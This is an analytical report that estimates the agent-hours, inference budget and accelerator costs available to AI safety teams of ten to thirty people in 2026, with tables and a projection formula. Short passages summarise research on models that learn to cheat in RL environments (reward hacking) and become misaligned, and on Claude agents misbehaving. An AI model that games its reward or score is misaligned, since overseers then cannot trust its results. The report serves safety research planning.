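With one agent, each agent-hour costs $24. With ten, it costs $2.40.

Memory limits how many agents can share the copy. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 144 of those at two bytes per parameter. A model of this size typically needs about a third of a megabyte for each token of a transcript. In the first section's base case, the agent's transcript averages about 150,000 tokens, which would take up about 50 gigabytes. About ten such agents would fit in the remaining memory at once.

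A frontier-size model needs more hardware. Assuming it has two trillion parameters and uses one byte for each, its weights alone would fill 25 H100s. A team might then reserve 32, which would cost $96 an hour, or about $69,000 for 30 days.

| Agents sharing the copy | Cost per agent-hour on 8 GPUs | Cost per agent-hour on 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | $96.00 |
| 5 | $4.80 | $19.20 |
| 10 | $2.40 | $9.60 |
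| 50, with much shorter transcripts | $0.48 | $1.92 |

By the earlier estimates, an agent-hour in the base case costs the company between $0.50 and $1.13 to serve on the shared model. With ten agents on the 32-GPU copy, each agent-hour would cost 8 to 19 times as much. In many experiments, though, the team is studying the custom model, and its agents can run on the shared one.

Idle time makes a custom copy more expensive. If ten agents use the eight-GPU copy only eight hours a day on 21 workdays, each agent-hour costs about $10, unless the team gives up the GPUs at night. A company can keep a helpful-only version busier by letting every team that tests dangerous capabilities share it. To study 20 checkpoints, a team can load them one at a time and run all the prompts on each. At two hours per checkpoint on 32 GPUs, this costs $3,840.

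Training a full copy takes far more memory than serving it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the two-trillion-parameter model would need 32 terabytes, the capacity of 400 H100s. Reserving those for the 60 hours of the Opus 4.8 run would cost $72,000, 300 times the cost of inference for one agent. Adapters need much less memory. The agents in the August study probably used adapters or another memory-saving method to train their 72-billion-parameter model, because full training would have needed almost twice the memory of the eight H100s each agent had.

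### Open-weight models as a substitute

A team that can't train its company's models can use open-weight models instead, as the automated alignment studies mostly did. It can train them however it likes, examine their internal activity and remove their refusals. Chen and colleagues chose different models for different failures. They avoided models that scored above 0.9 on a benchmark, because these had little room to improve, and models that scored below 0.05, because these may be unable to do the task at all.

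Larger open-weight models can reveal problems that matter for frontier models too. When agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters, their highest-scoring solution scored more than twice as high as the best one Chen and colleagues accepted. But it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 solutions that failed the checks, 69 had this problem.

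Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. But Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May and Opus 5 in late July, so a model can be out of date within four months. The models in the August study were much further behind, since the one with 72 billion parameters dates from 2024. The strongest open-weight models also tend to be much larger, so serving a private copy may cost closer to $69,000 a month than $17,300.

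Researchers can use open models to check some findings that companies made with private access. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in its production RL environments became misaligned in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside a company's production training. They published their code and some of their checkpoints. The "(Some)" in the title suggests that they reproduced the effect only in part.

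Whether an open-weight model is good enough depends on the question.

| Question | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|
| Can a detector catch a model trained to deceive? | Usually, for a first test |
| Which training methods reduce sycophancy? | For the search, but not for confirming the result |
| Could the company's next model help someone build a weapon? | No, the team needs a helpful-only version of that model |
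| Which stage of the company's training produced a trait? | No, the team needs checkpoints and training data |
| Do the company's safeguards stop jailbreaks? | No, the team needs the deployed system |

Confirming a result matters because methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. The April study's method improved small Qwen models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

A smaller model from the same company can be a useful compromise. It needs fewer accelerators than a frontier model, and the company may be more willing to let its safety team train it. *Teaching Claude why* investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved when they worked as agents. For this work, Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a Haiku-class model. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model, and that its alignment training failed to discourage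 it because nearly all of that training was ordinary chat without tools. An open-weight model couldn't have settled this, because the answer depended on Anthropic's own training.

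## An estimate for teams of ten, twenty and thirty people

In August 2026, a safety team of twenty would have used about 10,400 agent-hours a month if its members had used agents as much as the average OpenAI researcher. Under a tight allowance, the same team might have had fewer than 3,400. If every member had spent as much as OpenAI's heaviest users, the team could have had up to 77,000. All three figures are inferences from what other researchers use.

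In the cases so far, safety researchers have had trouble getting things that a company must set aside or unlock for them, such as a block of GPUs, a paused model or a helpful-only version. There is no public evidence that a frontier company has refused them ordinary agent sessions. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents during the same months that OpenAI restricted its best models, and the only limits Anthropic announced during the spring shortage applied to customers.

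Measured use at OpenAI is a better starting point for the estimate than an equal split of Anthropic's R&D compute. The median OpenAI researcher was using inference at a rate of about $150,000 a year in August, even at API prices, while an equal split at Anthropic would give each researcher millions of dollars' worth of compute a year.

### Three cases for August 2026

The table gives agent-hours for a month of 21 workdays.

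| Case | Agent-hours per person per workday | 10 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: at most one agent-workday each | up to 8 | up to 1,680 | up to 3,360 | up to 5,040 |
| Central: the OpenAI average | 24.8 | 5,200 | 10,400 | 15,600 |
| High: everyone spends $7,000 a day | up to 184 | up to 39,000 | up to 77,000 | up to 116,000 |

OpenAI's research organisation as a whole was below the low case until June. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agent running time rose elevenfold between May and October, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. The May average was therefore about 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or nearly six agent-hours per workday over a five-day week.

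A team could be in the low case because its company caps agent use, or by chance. If OpenAI's spending follows a lognormal distribution, the top tenth of researchers account for about 74% of it. Ten researchers picked at random have a 35% chance of including none of these heavy users, and the members of such a team would spend, on average, about 29% as much as the average researcher. If agent-hours are distributed like spending, its members would average about seven agent-hours per workday, slightly less than in the low case. The chance of having no heavy users is 12% for a team of twenty and 4% for a team of thirty, so the central case is a safer guide for larger teams.

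The central case assumes that the company treats the safety team like any other group of researchers. A team of twenty would then keep about 21 agents running around the clock on workdays, or 62 during an eight-hour day. Anthropic's reported compute shares offer some support for this assumption, since they suggest that its safety staff get 0.7 to 1.2 times their headcount share of compute for AI-driven research. Applied to the central case, that range gives a team of twenty 7,300 to 12,500 agent-hours.

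The high case is $7,000 a day, the 90th percentile of spending at OpenAI, divided by $38 per agent-hour. Since $38 is the minimum average cost, twenty people could buy at most 77,000 agent-hours with this money. At the $150 per agent-hour that the lognormal distribution implies, they would get 19,600, about twice the central case.

The ceiling may be too low. If OpenAI's percentiles leave out people who don't use agents, the minimum cost could be $30 and the ceiling 98,000. A team could also exceed the ceiling by using cheap agents like those in Anthropic's August experiment, which cost about $4 an hour. But few people could use so many hours. In June, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent turns a day, about a third of what the high case assumes for each team member.

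### The estimate in dollars

Twenty people who each use $600 of inference a day would use $3 million over 250 workdays at API prices. At $7,000 each a day, they would use $35 million, or $1.75 million per person. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI spending, estimates that a researcher at the 90th percentile uses $2.5 million a year, a figure that apparently includes weekends and holidays.

At $38 per agent-hour, the central case costs about $4.7 million a year. The $3 million figure is lower because it is based on a median of $600, while the central case uses an average of 24.8 agent-hours, which heavy users raise.

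If serving costs 15% of the API price, as estimated earlier, the inference priced at $3 million through the API costs the company about $450,000, and the inference priced at $35 million costs it about $5.3 million.

These amounts can be compared with the 0.3%, 1% and 3% from the debate over *Ten people on the inside*. That debate concerned ten people among 1,000 researchers, which is the same 1% share as twenty among the 2,000 guessed earlier for Anthropic. The lower end of each range uses Anthropic's R&D spending in early 2026, and the upper end uses the high estimate for the third quarter.

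| Basis for a team of twenty | Company's cost per year | If a tenth goes to agents |
|---|---|---|
| $600 a day each | $0.45 million | not applicable |
| $7,000 a day each | $5.3 million | not applicable |
| 0.3% of R&D compute | $36–78 million | $3.6–7.8 million |
| 1% of R&D compute | $119–260 million | $12–26 million |
| 3% of R&D compute | $357–780 million | $36–78 million |

Even 0.3% of R&D compute is worth at least 80 times as much as the inference that twenty median researchers use, mainly because R&D compute also includes training runs and experiments. If agents use a tenth of R&D compute, a team with a 0.3% share would have about as much to spend on agents as in the high case.

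An equal split would still give the team at least $12 million a year for agents, 26 times the cost of median use. The guess that agents use a tenth of R&D compute may be too high, since an equal split would match the central case only if they used 0.3% to 0.6%. The comparison also combines OpenAI's usage with Anthropic's accounts, and Anthropic may run many more agents per researcher.

The share method estimates how much compute a company could give a team, while OpenAI's figures measure how much researchers chose to use. The share method is therefore better for estimating how large an experiment a team could run, and measured use for estimating how many agents it would have working.

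### Reductions for limits, restrictions and supervision

OpenAI's August average already reflects some of the problems that could reduce a team's agent-hours. OpenAI collected the data while its July and August restrictions were in force, under whatever limits it sets for staff, and from people who had to supervise their own agents. Subtracting the full effect of each problem from the central case would therefore count some of it twice. The reductions are more useful for estimating what happens if these problems affect a safety team more than they affect the average OpenAI researcher.

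The table applies moderate reductions to a team of twenty, one after another:

- **Rationing:** the company halves staff usage during the peak hours that Anthropic used in March, which costs a team with office hours in San Francisco an eighth of its agent-hours.
- **Restrictions:** the team loses its best model for eight weeks of the year but moves 85% of the work to other models, so it loses about 2%.
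- **Special models:** a tenth of the remaining agent-hours would go to experiments that need a helpful-only or fine-tunable model the team can't get. This share is invented.
- **Supervision:** each person spends six hours a day directing agents. Each task takes an agent two hours and a person 22.5 minutes, as in the earlier example, so one person can supervise at most 32 agent-hours a day.

| Agent-hours per month, team of twenty | Low case | Central case | High case |
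|---|---|---|---|
| Before reductions | 3,360 | 10,400 | 77,000 |
| After rationing | 2,940 | 9,100 | 68,000 |
| After restrictions | 2,870 | 8,900 | 66,000 |
| After missing model access | 2,580 | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| After the supervision limit | 2,580 | 8,000 | 13,400 |

In the low case, the allowance limits the team. Eight agent-hours take only an hour and a half of a person's attention, so everyone could direct more agents if the company let them. The allowance also limits the team in the central case, but only if checking is quick. If each check takes 30 minutes instead of 10, supervising 24.8 agent-hours takes almost nine hours.

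Supervision is the biggest problem in the high case. If each two-hour task needs 22.5 minutes of attention, directing 184 agent-hours a day would take each person about 35 hours. To fit supervision into six hours a day, the team would need agents that run much longer between checks, with each 22.5 minutes of attention covering 11.5 agent-hours. That is possible for experiments with an automatic score, like Anthropic's, but much harder for most other safety work.

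Less favourable assumptions cut the central case by more than half. Suppose the team works London office hours and loses a quarter of its agent-hours to rationing, can't switch models during the eight weeks, and loses a fifth of what remains because it can't get special models. It would have 5,300 agent-hours left. If its members also needed 30 minutes for each check and could direct agents for only four hours a day, they could supervise 4,700. The high case would also fall to 4,700, because a bigger budget doesn't give the team more time to supervise.

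The supervision limit is the least certain of these reductions. October's 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day equal about 64 agent-hours per workday, twice the moderate limit of 32, so OpenAI's average researcher was already running more agents than the example allows. Some of this probably came from subagents and overnight runs. But more running time doesn't mean people checked all the work, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) notes that running time is a poor measure of quality.

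According to the same article, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. In a safety team whose agents share code and findings, one unnoticed mistake could likewise spread to several experiments.

The type of work affects the limit less than the time each check takes. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. A researcher who spends 15 minutes on each task that doesn't succeed can direct about six agents on communication or five on infrastructure, though 15 minutes may not be enough to fix a failed infrastructure task.

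The reductions also count every agent-hour equally, though an hour on an older model may be worth less. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. During a restriction, a team would probably switch to a model only months old, so it would lose less than this comparison suggests.

### Which assumptions matter most

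The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from the central case for a team of twenty. The row for cost per agent-hour also uses the high case's budget of $7,000 per person.

| Assumption | Range | Agent-hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours per person per workday | 8 to 184 | 3,360–77,000 |
| Month of the OpenAI data | May to October 2026 | 2,400–26,800 |
| Team's share relative to headcount (*m*) | 0.3 to 3 | 3,100–31,000 |
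| Daily spending cap per person, at $38 an hour | $200 or none | 2,200–10,400 |
| Cost per agent-hour, with $7,000 a day | $150 or $38 | 19,600–77,000 |
| Supervision limit per person per workday | 11.3 or 32 agent-hours | 4,700–10,400 |
| Loss to peak-hour rationing | A quarter or none | 7,800–10,400 |
| Loss to missing model access | A fifth or none | 8,300–10,400 |
| Loss to eight weeks of restrictions | 15% or 2% | 8,800–10,200 |

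The estimate depends most on how much each person uses agents, which varies 23-fold between the low and high cases. One person who uses 184 agent-hours a day matches the combined use of seven average researchers. Two teams of the same size at the same company could therefore have very different totals even if the company favours neither.

The choice of month has the next largest effect on the estimate. Estimating a team's usage from the May average would give less than a quarter of the August figure and a tenth of the October one. Greenblatt and Shah's disagreement about how much compute a small team could get matters almost as much, since their multipliers also differ by a factor of ten.

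Peak-hour rationing and security restrictions reduce the annual total much less than a strict spending cap would. If a frontier company gave each member of its safety team the $200 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers, twenty people would have about 2,200 agent-hours a month at OpenAI's average cost. At the $4 an hour of Anthropic's August experiment, they would have 21,000. A team with a tight dollar budget could therefore gain a lot by choosing cheaper models and keeping transcripts short.

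### What 10,400 agent-hours could do

In the central case, a team of twenty would have enough inference each month for 13 projects the size of Anthropic's April experiment (800 agent-hours each) or 43 runs the size of the August ones (240 agent-hours each).

| Team of twenty | Agent-hours per month | April-sized projects | August-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 3,360 | 4 | 14 |
| Central case | 10,400 | 13 | 43 |
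| High case | 77,000 | 97 | 322 |

A team that ran 13 projects would have no agents left for anything else. A more realistic month might include four April-sized projects and ten August-sized runs, which together would use 5,600 agent-hours. The remaining 4,800 would give each person about 11 agent-hours per workday for coding, analysing results and monitoring experiments.

The projects would also need accelerators, which the estimate doesn't include. If training again cost $18 per agent-hour, as it may have in April, 13 projects would need about $187,000 of accelerator time a month. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that would keep about 85 accelerators running continuously. A team with the agents but not the accelerators would have to choose projects that need less training. At OpenAI, by contrast, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and the company expects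 compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

Each project also needs a problem with a score that agents can't easily cheat. With 13 projects a month, the team would have to prepare a new problem about every one and a half workdays. Wen and colleagues, who ran the April experiment, think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Twenty people could probably prepare several good evaluations a month, but preparing 13 would leave them little time to study the results.

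Agents may add less to a safety team's ideas than to its experiments. According to Infobae, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Those working on post-training and safety monitoring said people had come up with all the ideas, while some pretraining researchers said that Codex had contributed important ones to the newer model. Only a few researchers gave accounts, and they covered only two models, but their answers suggest that a safety team with plenty of agent-hours would still need its people to decide what to investigate.

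The number of projects could be higher if OpenAI counts only working time while Anthropic's 800 hours include waiting. If half of those hours were waiting time, the central case would cover 26 projects.

### How to update the estimate

The August figures were out of date within two months. October's average of 64 agent-hours per workday is 2.6 times the August average, and it raises the central case for twenty people from 10,400 agent-hours a month to about 26,800. These October numbers depend on Infobae's statement that the figure it reports is per calendar day. If that figure is per workday, the average is only 45.6 agent-hours and the monthly total is 19,200.

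The conversion also affects cost. The minimum average cost is about $51 per agent-hour if OpenAI's October spending is per workday, or the $71 calculated earlier if spending is per calendar day too. Turning a dollar budget into agent-hours requires knowing which applies.

Agent-hours can be updated with

*H* = *N* × *D* × min[*h* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *x*), *k*]

where

- *H* is the team's agent-hours per month
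- *N* is the number of people
- *D* is the number of workdays in the month
- *h* is the average number of agent-hours per person per workday
- *r*, *s* and *x* are the fractions lost to rationing, security restrictions and missing model access
- *k* is the most agent-hours one person can supervise per workday.

The "min" means the team gets whichever is smaller, the hours left after the reductions or the hours its people can supervise. With 20 people, 21 workdays, *h* = 24.8, *r* = 0.125, *s* = 0.023, *x* = 0.1 and *k* = 32, the formula gives the 8,000 in the reductions table. If *h* already includes one of the losses, as OpenAI's data partly do, the reader should reduce the fraction for that loss or set it to zero.

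When a company publishes only its spending, dividing average (not median) daily spending by the cost of an agent-hour gives an estimate of *h*. A team with a fixed daily budget can divide its budget per person by the same cost.

For dates after the latest data, a rough projection is

*h* = 24.8 × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

where *t* is the number of days since mid-August 2026 and *T* is the number of days it takes for use to double. OpenAI's figures for May, August and October all fit a doubling time of about 44 days. At that rate, the average researcher would pass the high case of 184 agent-hours per workday around 20 December 2026.

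Spending has grown even faster. By Tunguz's reading of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March, so the $600 a day in mid-August was a fortyfold increase in under five months. Median spending then quadrupled by October, which means it doubled about once a month over the whole period.

This growth can't continue for long. Doubling every 44 days would increase agent use more than 300-fold in a year, while OpenAI's computing capacity has roughly tripled each year. Agents could take a larger share of the company's compute for a while, but eventually their use could grow only as fast as compute and efficiency allow. A projection more than two or three months ahead is much less reliable than a new measurement.

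Efficiency gains could postpone that point. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped it cut serving costs by 20%. If customer demand stays constant, a 20% saving lets the same budget serve 25% more agents. OpenAI also plans to start using its own inference chip, Jalapeño, by the end of the year. In tests on three public models, the chip's peak output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens as that of the commercial systems it was compared with. A team with its own accelerators could run more agents straight away, but a team with a budget in API dollars would have to wait until OpenAI lowered its prices.
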